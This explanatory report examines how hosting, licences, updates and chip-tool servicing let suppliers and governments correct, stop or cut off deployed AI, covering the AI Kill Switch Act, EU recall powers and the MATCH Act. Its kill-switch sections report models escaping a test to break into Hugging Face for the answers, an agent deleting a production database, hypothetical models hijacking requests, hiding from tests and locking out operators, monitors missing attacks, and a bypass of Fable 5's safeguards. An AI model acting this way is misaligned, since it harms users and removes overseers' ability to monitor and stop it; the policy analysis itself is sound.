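# Servicing, updates and remote maintenance as levers over deployed AI systems

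## What a deployed AI system still needs from its suppliers

Organisations that deploy an AI system usually still depend on the firms that built it. One company may run the model on its own computers and charge for each request. Others provide new versions, software for the chips, or technicians and spare parts. In this report, a supplier is any firm that a deployed system still depends on, whether it develops models, rents out computers, makes chips or builds chipmaking machines. A service tie is any such continuing dependence.

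Some AI safety researchers see service ties as a way to correct or stop a model that proves dangerous after release. Some officials see them as a way to keep AI out of a rival state's hands, usually through export controls, which are laws that require government permission before goods, software or technical help go to certain foreign persons or places. Both groups assume that the supplier has real control over the system, but whether it does depends a good deal on where the system runs.

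### Where the model runs

A hospital might want a large language model, a system that reads and writes text, to transcribe referral letters and answer questions about the hospital's rules. The simplest option is a hosted model, which runs on computers that its developer or a cloud company controls. The hospital has only an account, and its software sends each request over a network and receives an answer.

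*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) notes that hospitals in many countries do not permit outside language-model services for clinical data. Enda, Saito and colleagues explain in *The LLENS Platform for On-Premises Large Language Model Agents* (2026) that Hokkaido University Hospital in Sapporo cannot use cloud language models on its patient data because the data stay inside a closed network.

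The alternative is on-premises deployment, in which the model runs on computers the customer controls, sometimes with no link to outside networks. This does not by itself end the supplier's control. Microsoft sells versions of its speech, translation and document-reading tools that run without an internet connection, but customers must apply for them, and Microsoft accepts only those it regards as strategic customers or partners. The customer then pays for a calendar year at a time and installs a licence file, which acts as a key to encrypted parts of the software. In *How to extend validity of disconnected container license?*, a Microsoft employee, navba-MSFT (2024), told one user that the file cannot run the software after its expiry date. The customer therefore needs Microsoft's consent every year to keep using the software, even on computers with no outside connection.

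Hokkaido chose an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make it work) and run it. Since 14 September 2026 the hospital has run Kimi K2.6, a model of about a trillion parameters from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on its network, using a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. The model scored 480 out of 500 on the 2026 Japanese medical licensing examination, which Enda and colleagues report is 13 points below the best cloud models. It needs no yearly key, and Moonshot cannot switch it off remotely because the network is closed.

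"On-premises" describes where a model runs and "open-weight" describes who may hold a copy, so a model can be one without being the other. Cloud companies also host open-weight models, and customers who use them that way depend on the host much as they would with any other hosted model. On-premises equipment accounted for 15.9% of world spending on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2025, according to figures from the research firm IDC in *From Overloaded to Guaranteed* (2026). Its attractions include privacy and cost. The same paper compares a hospital's one-time cost of $150,000 for a server with $900,000 a year for an equivalent hosted workload. That comparison uses the prices of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and counts only hardware in the hospital's on-premises costs.

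### The services and how soon a customer misses them

The times below are rough, especially in the last three rows, where they depend heavily on how many machines the customer owns and what it has in stock.

| Service | Who supplies it | When the customer feels the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Running a hosted model | Model developer or cloud company | Within seconds, when the next request fails |
| Model updates | Model developer | Over months, as the model ages |
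| Safety classifiers | Developer for a hosted model; usually the customer for a model it runs itself | Protection ends at once, but users may notice nothing |
| Fine-tuning | Developer's platform, or the customer's own staff | When the customer next wants to change the model |
| Drivers and firmware | Chip maker and server builder | Months or years, sooner if someone finds a security flaw |
| Chip repair and parts | Chip maker, server builder or an independent repairer | Months or years for a large fleet; possibly one bad day for a single server |
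| Servicing of chip-making machines | ASML and other toolmakers | Weeks or months at the factory, much later for users of the chips |

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Developers of hosted models can run classifiers beside the model, out of the customer's reach. A hospital with its own copy of a model has to build its own safeguards. Hokkaido's team decides which tools each group of staff can use, records the model's tool calls, and confines model-written code to an isolated space that connects to the outside only through approved interfaces. Enda and colleagues accept that instructions planted in an attachment could still mislead the model. If that happened, their safeguards would let it alter only that user's conversation and workspace, and any shared folders the user may write to.

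A supplier can withdraw a service for a model that is still running. One such service is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples to change how it behaves. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026, and remaining customers cannot start new jobs there from 6 January 2027. Models they have already tuned last only as long as the base model is available. A hospital that had tuned GPT-4.1 would therefore lose its version on 14 January 2027, eight days after it lost the ability to tune a replacement on the platform.

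Customers can do some of this work themselves. *Comparison of techniques for fine-tuning open-weight models for entity extraction* (2026) found that a small open-weight model matched a leading hosted one at extracting information from radiology reports, after training that fitted on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. This was one narrow task, so the result does not show that a hospital could match a hosted model on every task.

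Drivers (the programs through which an operating system uses a chip) and firmware (the built-in software that starts and controls a piece of hardware) keep working after support ends. Problems arise when a new model needs a newer driver, or when someone discovers a security flaw that only the manufacturer can fix. Isolating the server reduces the security risk but does not remove it. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* warns that locally hosted systems can still leak patient data through software flaws, configuration mistakes or a compromised supply chain.

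Chips fail a few at a time, so an owner of thousands loses capacity gradually and can reuse parts from failed machines. Hokkaido, by contrast, runs its platform on one server with eight chips, and a fault in a component they all share could stop the whole service until someone repaired it.

The makers of AI chips have suppliers of their own. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a supply chain concentrated in a few companies: Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates them, and the Dutch firm ASML and some others make the manufacturing equipment. Fortune (2024) reported that ASML's lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, need constant maintenance. ASML says it fills more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours, from stocks it keeps near its customers. Maintenance and upgrades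 brought the company 8.2 billion euros in 2025, a quarter of its revenue, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

The American analyst Paul Triolo predicted in BusinessLIVE (2024) that a Chinese chipmaker would decline over weeks or months if its supplier lost permission to service its machines. He added that Chinese companies have generally found ways around American restrictions. The hospital in Sapporo would not notice such a decline until it tried to buy replacement chips and found them scarce.

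### Sight and the power to stop

A service tie can let its holder see what a system does, change or stop the system, or both. Hosting allows both. When Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in 2026, it required 30-day retention of customer data so that it could study and block attempts to get around the safeguards (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). It could also turn the model off. Microsoft can see much less through its offline tools. The software records usage totals on the customer's own disk, and Microsoft can let the licence expire without ever having seen a document the software processed. Moonshot can neither see nor control what the copy in Sapporo does.

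The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) drew the same distinction for states in *Weaponised interdependence*. They argue that traffic in economic networks comes to run through a few heavily connected points, or hubs, because newcomers join the network that others already use and firms look for efficiency. A state with authority over a hub can use it in two ways, even though nobody designed it as an instrument of state power. It can collect the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's plan for a building in which a few people at the centre could observe everyone else. It can also limit or penalise other people's use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

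To use a hub as a lever, a state needs control of the territory where the hub sits, and also laws and agencies that let it give orders to the firms concerned. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT with the internet. SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels, carries payment messages for about 11,000 financial institutions. When the United States and its European allies agreed, they could obtain its data and also shut banks out. On the internet, the United States gathered enormous quantities of information from American companies and cables, but it had no legal means of making those companies cut other countries off.

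The theory applies fairly directly to hosted AI. In Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls*, the campaign group Open Rights Group warned that US authorities can demand data stored in Britain from cloud companies bound by US law. The article also raised the possibility that a US order could cut off services.

Farrell and Newman's argument fits open-weight models badly. They acknowledge that a market without hubs, such as oil, offers no single point of control, and a model that thousands of people have downloaded is in much the same position. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, concludes that a government that holds the weights controls the capability on its own terms, whatever a vendor later decides. The paper is polemical, but its point is hard to fault when applied to the model itself. It doesn't extend to chips, since a ministry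 with the weights on its own disks still has to buy processors from the concentrated industry that O'Gara and colleagues describe.

Targets also adapt. After Washington excluded the Chinese telecom firm ZTE from global supply chains, China's government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network only while they gain more than they lose by staying. They think the largest danger to American leverage would be losing allies, who are best placed to build alternatives.

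### Cut-off, change and lapse

When a customer's AI system stops working or starts working differently, the cause may be any of three events that news reports tend not to distinguish.

A cut-off is a deliberate end or suspension of a service, by the supplier's choice or on a government's order. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic received an export control directive and disabled two models for all its customers, although the order covered only foreign nationals. The US government had found a legal way to cut off hosted AI, something it had lacked for the internet.

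When a supplier changes a service through an update, the service keeps running but behaves differently. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the version of its programming interface dated 21 October 2026 rejects "temperature", a setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, and two related settings. Hokkaido's team used temperature 0 when it compared candidate models, and it can keep using that setting indefinitely on its own server. Sometimes the supplier replaces the model itself. Change Radar's *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, lists automatic upgrades of standard GPT-4o deployments on Microsoft's cloud from 9 March 2026.

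A lapse ends a service without targeting any particular customer, and most lapses are model retirements. Anthropic retired eight Claude models during 2026 on the platforms it operates, where customers get at least 60 days' notice before requests to a retired model return an error. Sonnet 4.5 was retired on 30 November, two months after the announcement. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, but it may move faster where safety or compliance requires it, and preview models may get two weeks. The cloud company DigitalOcean gives 14 days. A supplier's insolvency could also cause a lapse, with no promise of notice.

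A lapse and a cut-off can be hard to tell apart. If Microsoft declines to renew a licence because the yearly plan has ended, the service has lapsed, whereas if it declines because a government has asked it to, the service has been cut off, but the customer may see the same error in both cases. The difference matters when past cases are used as evidence, because how customers coped when they had two months to move to a recommended replacement shows little about how customers cope when they have only an afternoon.

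Whether anyone can use a service tie as a lever depends on whether the tie reaches the system, whether the target can replace what it loses, and how much harm using the lever would do. In Sapporo, Moonshot's tie does not reach the system, and Nvidia's does only when something breaks or needs a patch. A target may be able to turn to another supplier, a local repairer or its own staff. A hospital that loses one hosted model has several others to try, while a chip factory that loses ASML has far fewer alternatives. Using the lever may lead the supplier's customers to look elsewhere and leave people relying on systems that nobody patches.

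## The case for suppliers who can correct and stop deployed models

Developers test their models before release, but the tests miss some dangers, so someone has to be able to act afterwards. A developer that hosts its model can restrict it for every customer at once. A customer that runs its own copy may never hear about a fault, or may hear about it and keep using the model anyway. For people who worry mainly about accidents and misuse, the supplier's ability to correct or stop a deployed model is a safety feature worth keeping.

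O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, turned this argument into a plan. A deployment correction is a change to a model's access, features or operation, made after release to reduce a risk. They expect such corrections to be needed because methods for testing models are young and a general-purpose model has far more uses than anyone can try. Some dangers also appear only when a model is connected to other software or targeted by a determined attacker. A deceptive model might recognise a test and behave well until the test is over.

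A model can also become more capable after testing, as users connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a developer that raises its hourly limit on prompts after a long period of safe use. The higher limit makes autonomous agents practical for the first time, which tests under the old limit could not have shown. Someone then uses the agents to destabilise a small country's government.

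Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5. Customers were already using the model when the US government learned of the problem and issued the order that led to the June suspension.

### From one blocked account to a full shutdown

The mildest corrections affect single users. A developer can block an account or limit how many prompts a user sends in an hour. It can also restrict the model to an approved list of users, so that an ambulance service keeps its access while the general public loses it. It can filter dangerous answers, stop offering fine-tuning, reduce how much text the model can take in at once, or stop the model from browsing the web. It can ban uses in which a failure could kill someone. The most drastic options are to take the model off the market,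 cut the power to the machines that run it, or destroy its files.

O'Brien and colleagues fit these tools into a four-stage process adapted from cybersecurity. In preparation, the developer lists the threats it expects, sets thresholds for action, agrees on fallbacks with customers and decides who may order a response. During monitoring, it watches how people use the model, retests it, and sorts real incidents from false alarms. In execution, it contains the harm and fixes the cause, though the fix may take much longer. In recovery, it decides whether the model is safe to restore, compensates customers and works out why its earlier checks failed.

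Another invented case shows why the preparation matters. A week after release, a model begins hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power for a task that one user has set it. When complaints exceed 3% of answers, the system automatically shuts out everyone except a short list of essential users, who keep getting answers about biology that they never asked for. By five in the morning the security team has concluded that it is dealing with a hack. The chief executive is asleep, but the team leader shuts the model down because the written plan allows it. The team discovers only afterwards that the model itself was hijacking the requests.

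O'Brien and colleagues list many obstacles to the plan. The worst threats have no precedent, so a developer may be watching for the wrong things. Monitoring produces more data than analysts can read, and too many false alarms lead them to ignore real ones. A skilled attacker, or a capable model, may avoid detection altogether. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) illustrates this last problem with Anthropic's own tests, reported with its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught eight in every run and missed 20 in every run.

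Suppliers may also have little time to act. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Axios reports that OpenAI now requires staff to pause an agent's work when its monitoring system raises an alert about the agent, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

A developer may also be reluctant to shut down a model, because doing so breaks customers' products, may breach promises about reliability, and sends business to competitors who may be less careful. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had been out long enough for much to depend on it. They expect withdrawals to become harder as customers build more on each model.

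All of this assumes that the developer still controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues make that control a prerequisite for their framework and exclude open-weight models, because a developer could hardly enforce restrictions on them.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, brought the idea to the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, whose main section has the phrase "graduated deployment-corrections framework" in its title. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lieu wrote in *AI is already too powerful* (2026) that the models were looking for the answers to the test.

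The bill covers a company only if it meets three conditions. The company must operate an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at current American cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system. It must offer that technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar. It and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts suppliers whose systems are for personal, academic or non-commercial use only. Nikki Bhargava of the law firm Reed Smith, interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, expects few companies to reach the revenue threshold and thinks businesses that only use something like ChatGPT would fall outside the law.

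Read strictly, the revenue condition leaves out a model in its first months on the market, because a new model earned nothing the year before. Nobody has much experience with the model in those months. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could fix this. The bill tells the department, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, to revise the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

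Within the same 90 days, DHS would have to write rules that oblige covered companies to keep four technical abilities:

- to stop the model from producing answers;
- to end users' access to it;
- to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or DHS considers risky;
- to shut the system down.

Companies would also have to report an incident within 15 days of learning about it. Voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown would follow within 180 days, possibly three months after the binding rules.

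The milder measures have a weaker legal footing. DHS must consider, but need not impose, requirements that companies be able to slow a model down, cut its computing power, disable one of its capabilities, or move the operations that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but DHS does not have to try a milder measure before ordering a shutdown. The text is therefore looser than Lieu's description of the response as "graduated by design", with shutdown only when nothing less will do.

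Four kinds of event count as incidents:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

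The last of these has no minimum level of harm. Lieu describes an AI agent that deleted a software company's production database in April 2026 while trying to fix a login problem. If the agent had been running on a covered model, DHS could probably have called the deletion a loss of control, though a nationwide shutdown would have been disproportionate.

In other respects the definition is narrow. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as an answer to both the Hugging Face breach and the flaw in Fable 5, but it fits neither well. An incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released. The bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts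 to find a system's flaws) as work in a controlled environment, so DHS might argue that the test ended when the models got out. DHS would still have to deal with the condition that a covered company offers the technology to third parties. The Fable 5 flaw was a gap in the model's safeguards, which is not by itself one of the bill's four kinds of incident. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain some of the poor fit.

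The emergency power belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary can use it only after determining that an incident has occurred, so a credible risk is not enough. The company must carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. DHS checks compliance by audit or inspection and reports to Congress.

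A company that objects has 48 hours to petition DHS, and the order stays in force meanwhile. DHS has five days to decide, and if it misses the deadline, the petition fails. The company can also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no deadline for the court, no expiry date for orders, and no test for switching the model back on. O'Brien and colleagues devote a whole stage of their process to the question of switching a model back on.

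After notice and a hearing, ordinary violations would cost a company up to $2 million a day, and violations of the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that only just met the revenue condition would lose a year's income from the model in 25 days. Minor breaches that a company corrects within 30 days of discovery would not count.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants a vote before this Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't get one, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would be better placed to try then, since House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-ranking post and will control the chamber from January. In Britain, members of the House of Lords called for a kill switch in September (Fadilpašić 2026, *Lords call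 for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*), but the government had turned them down by the middle of the month (Hale 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*).

### Withdrawal and recall in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024, modelled on its rules for unsafe products, already provides comparable powers. A provider that has reason to believe its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. High-risk uses include recruitment and some medical devices. National authorities can also order corrective action, withdrawal or recall, with a deadline of at most 15 working days. The European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind that chatbots run on. A developer that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide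 turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers, while recall means getting it back from existing customers or disabling their use of it. Neither power depends on a revenue threshold or on the supplier hosting the system, so European law covers some suppliers that the American bill would not.

As adopted, the Act gave the Commission its powers over general-purpose models from 2 August 2026 and set the same date for most of the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those duties, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The high-risk duties may not bind providers yet, depending on whether that proposal was adopted.

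### Copies the supplier cannot reach

Lieu compares the kill switch to the recall of contaminated food, dangerous toys and defective cars. For a hosted model, a kill switch is more effective than a recall, because the developer can stop the model without the customer's help, whereas a carmaker cannot stop a car that its owner refuses to bring in. A downloaded model, such as the Sapporo hospital's, is harder to recall than a car, because its owner can also copy it and pass it on.

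In a television interview summarised in *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), Lieu conceded that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models. He called them "a difficult problem" because people can change them however they like after downloading them, and said he might bring them into an alert system later. He was going ahead because, he said, advanced closed models were already hacking other companies. That was a fair reply in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed such incidents during testing, but it will get weaker as open-weight models catch up.

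An uncontrolled model can also weaken the safeguards on a controlled one. O'Brien and colleagues describe a fictional company whose hosted model is well protected until the weights of a rival's model leak. Attackers use the leaked model to devise ways past the company's filters faster than it can block them. The company has to withdraw its own model from everyone, while the leaked model stays in circulation.

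Cloud companies could close part of the gap. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large-scale AI runs on rented computers, whoever developed the model, so a cloud company could help trace a dangerous open-weight model and shut it off. The wording of the Kill Switch Act might even cover a cloud company that earned $500 million a year from hosting one such model, despite Lieu's general statement. DHS may also consider how developers release their weights when it revises the definitions. None of this would affect a private server like the one in Sapporo. For developers that give their weights to a business partner, O'Brien and colleagues recommend a contract requiring the partner to carry out the developer's corrections. That seems workable for a handful of partners, though it depends on whether they comply.

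Even a hosted model might resist being stopped. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen, critics of the bill, open the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked its operators out. The scenario is a good argument against relying on a switch that runs through the same servers as the model, but a less convincing one against having a switch at all. Salesforce's MuleSoft, for instance, sells a product that blocks the credentials an agent needs to use other systems. According to Axios, the company says the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it. Stopping a model that runs across many machines is harder, and Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

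### Services that stop with the model

Bambauer and Nguyen's larger complaint is that a kill switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. They want lawmakers to focus instead on rigorous testing, secure design and resilience. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same worry about businesses that need to keep operating. O'Brien and colleagues favour the power to shut models down, but agree that using it could cause serious economic harm or deaths in some industries.

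Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that lawmakers have left it unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill names the official who decides. The other two questions are harder to answer from its text, because the idea of an unintended goal is so broad and the choice of measure depends so much on one official's judgment of what is proportionate.

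The sponsors reply that the status quo is cruder. Lieu argues that in June the government had to improvise with a trade law and had no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. His bill would offer intermediate steps and an appeal procedure. This is the sponsors' best argument, and it holds up even for someone who distrusts DHS, because the government has already shown that it will act without a law written for the purpose. The argument would be stronger if the bill made the intermediate steps compulsory and replaced the trade powers instead of adding to them.

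Supporters also expect customers to welcome the switch. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a group that backs the bill, predicts developers who can monitor and stop their agents will win business that their competitors cannot. Bhargava says some companies already ask for such powers in their contracts with AI vendors. But those companies want to stop a vendor's system themselves when it misbehaves on their premises. Under the bill, the government would decide, and a customer whose system is working well could lose it because of an incident elsewhere.

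The practical remedy is a fallback, and O'Brien and colleagues would have contracts require one (an earlier model, conventional software or human staff) wherever an interruption could do serious harm. They add that some jobs have no adequate fallback, and that it is safer to limit the AI's role in those jobs from the start. An earlier model can also serve as a fallback only until the supplier retires it. The Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to stop a model, but it would not require a hospital or a power company to be able to manage without it.

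## Refusing service to rival states, or keeping them dependent on it

The Kill Switch Act deals with AI models that go wrong, but other American lawmakers worry about rivals, above all China, using AI successfully. China still needs foreign machines to make advanced chips, and the companies that sell those machines repair and update them for years afterward. These lawmakers want the companies to stop servicing the machines in China, or to service them only with a government's permission.

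Some officials and companies would rather keep selling and servicing than refuse service, so that buyers stay dependent on American technology and have less reason to build their own. In early December 2026 the two sides were arguing over the MATCH Act, which Congress was preparing to attach to its annual defence bill.

### What the bill would restrict

Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 2 April. It would restrict certain machines throughout China and almost everything at certain factories. It would also apply to Russia, Iran and North Korea, though the dispute is about China.

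The countrywide restrictions cover equipment that China and the other listed countries do not make in high volume and to the market leader's standard. The original text named several kinds, most importantly immersion DUV lithography machines, which shine deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water. ASML is by far the largest supplier of these machines. The text also named cryogenic etch tools, which cut into chips at very low temperatures. ASML's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, hardly matter here because the company has never shipped one to China.

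The factory restrictions cover five Chinese companies. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) and Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) make memory chips, SMIC and Hua Hong make chips for other firms, and Huawei designs AI chips that compete with Nvidia's. The original bill also covered their affiliates and research partners, other advanced chip factories in China, and every Chinese company that makes chip tools. It generally exempted existing factories in China that foreign companies own and run.

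Remote software updates count as servicing. The definition covers work "whether in-person or remote" and lists installation, calibration, repair, training, troubleshooting, and updates to software or firmware. An ASML engineer in the Netherlands would be servicing a machine in Shanghai by sending it new firmware or by talking the factory's staff through a fault over the phone.

Washington has no obvious authority over a Dutch company that repairs a Dutch machine in China. The bill would establish that authority based on what the machine contains. It covers foreign products with any amount of controlled American content, and products containing chips that were presumably made with American technology. Almost any modern lithography machine would qualify. In Farrell and Newman's terms, the bill would give Washington legal authority over a hub in another country.

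Allies would get 150 days to adopt equivalent rules. American officials could extend an ally's deadline once, by up to 90 days, if they certified that the delay served national security and that the ally was taking concrete steps. After that, the United States would apply its own controls to the exports of any ally that had not acted. It could lift them once the ally's rules matched.

### From the committee to the defence bill

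Toolmakers in the United States and abroad objected to the breadth of the April text, and Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* (2026) describes how much of it Baumgartner then removed. His replacement, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), differs from the original in these respects:

| | Bill as introduced | Committee substitute |
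|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days |
| Single extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Sales of restricted machines | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required, with a presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required, with a policy of denial | Licence required |
| Chinese chipmakers singled out | CXMT, YMTC, SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong | CXMT, YMTC, SMIC |
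| Tools listed outright | Immersion DUV lithography, cryogenic etch and others | Immersion DUV lithography and some existing control categories |

The new basic deadline allowed as much time as the old one did with its full extension. Huawei was only partly exempt, since any factory in China that makes advanced chips would still be covered unless it was an existing foreign-owned plant.

The change to servicing was also smaller than it looks. Spare parts count as exports, and exports to the listed factories would still face a presumption of denial. An engineer might get a licence to repair a machine but be unable to bring the part it needs, unless officials treated the repair licence as covering both. Another clause would require officials to certify each year that servicing applications are reviewed "under the same standard". Because the clause before it sets out the presumption of denial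 for exports, a strict official could apply that presumption to servicing too.

On 22 April the committee adopted one more amendment from Baumgartner by voice vote and approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that by July lawmakers were moving to add it to the defence bill with two other measures. Of these, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Chip Security Act would require location tracking or stock checks for advanced chips sent abroad.

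Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The negotiated version gives allies 150 days again, and it would require companies such as ASML to get American permission to service restricted tools in China, rather than banning such servicing outright. Congress had not passed the defence bill by 4 December, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century, so the MATCH Act now has a much better chance of passing than it would alone.

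### Servicing limits already in force

Since October 2022, American law has required American toolmakers to get a licence before sending equipment, parts or technical help to Chinese factories that make advanced chips. American citizens, permanent residents and companies also need a licence to support such a factory, which includes servicing its machines, even when those machines are entirely foreign. Within a week of the rules' announcement, ASML had told its American employees to stop serving customers in China.

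A year later, the Commerce Department loosened the rule on individual Americans, exempting those who work for companies based in the United States or in listed allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. An American engineer at ASML therefore no longer needs a licence because of nationality alone, though an American company that makes chipmaking equipment still needs one to service an advanced Chinese factory.

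America's allies also restrict chipmaking tools and their servicing. The Netherlands restricted exports of some DUV machines in 2023, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. Emily Benson and Lexi Linafelter add in CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* that the Dutch and Japanese governments have also curbed the supply and servicing of tools at advanced Chinese factories, often discreetly and partly under American pressure. But their lists of restricted factories differ from the American list, so Dutch or Japanese companies are allowed to work at some factories where American companies are not.

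The Senate sponsors' main complaint in *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) is that allied companies provide tools and servicing that American companies are forbidden to sell, so China gets the help anyway and American firms lose the business. They add that Chinese buyers use subsidiaries and front companies to get around restrictions on named companies, which is why the sponsors want controls on some machines to cover all of China.

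A ban on new sales would also not affect the machines that Chinese factories already have. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who endorsed the bill, says China has used gaps in the rules to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of advanced tools. Refusing to service those tools is the only way to reduce what they can produce. Service is also harder to stockpile than equipment. A factory that expects a ban can order extra machines and parts, but it cannot store future software updates or an experienced engineer's help with future faults.

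The bill's sponsors want to end unfair competition, and they also want China to make fewer advanced chips. Washington could achieve the first aim without the bill by letting American firms back into the Chinese factories, but the sponsors would reject that because it would work against the second. To limit China's chip production, the bill has to cover ASML, whatever happens to its American competitors.

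### The case for keeping customers dependent

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the opposite case in July 2025, when he defended sales of a weakened Nvidia chip. He told CNBC that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers addicted to American technology. The argument depends partly on programmers' habits. Those who learn to write for Nvidia's chips build tools and products around them, so a Chinese rival has to persuade them to start again.

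President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order the same month. Groups of companies can propose packages that combine chips, data centres, models, security and applications, and the government can back the ones it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. One stated purpose of the order is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. A country that bought such a package would be tied to American suppliers for service at almost every level, from the chip's firmware to the hosted model.

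The packages must comply with export controls, so a lawmaker can consistently support both the programme and the MATCH Act, and many seem to. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act and, on the same day, voted 37 to 7 for a bill to promote exports of American AI systems and hardware. Forty-four members voted on each bill, so at least 29 must have voted for both. Most of the disagreement is about whether China should be one of the customers.

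In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied Congress to drop a chip restriction, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill, according to Faisal. Washington still permits case-by-case sales to China of Nvidia's H200 chip, which is a generation behind Blackwell.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made a related argument in October 2026, saying that limits on sales of its machines would only push Chinese rivals to develop their own tools faster. Dassen has a commercial interest, since ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. His interest doesn't make the prediction wrong, and CSIS, which doesn't sell the machines, makes the same one.

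Benson and Linafelter argue that a country gains power by making things others cannot do without, so every export Washington stops leaves it with less influence over what China does later. They see China's wish to build a complete chip industry as a reason to sell it more while it still needs the machines. They also think the restrictions work against the administration's own plan to spread American AI abroad.

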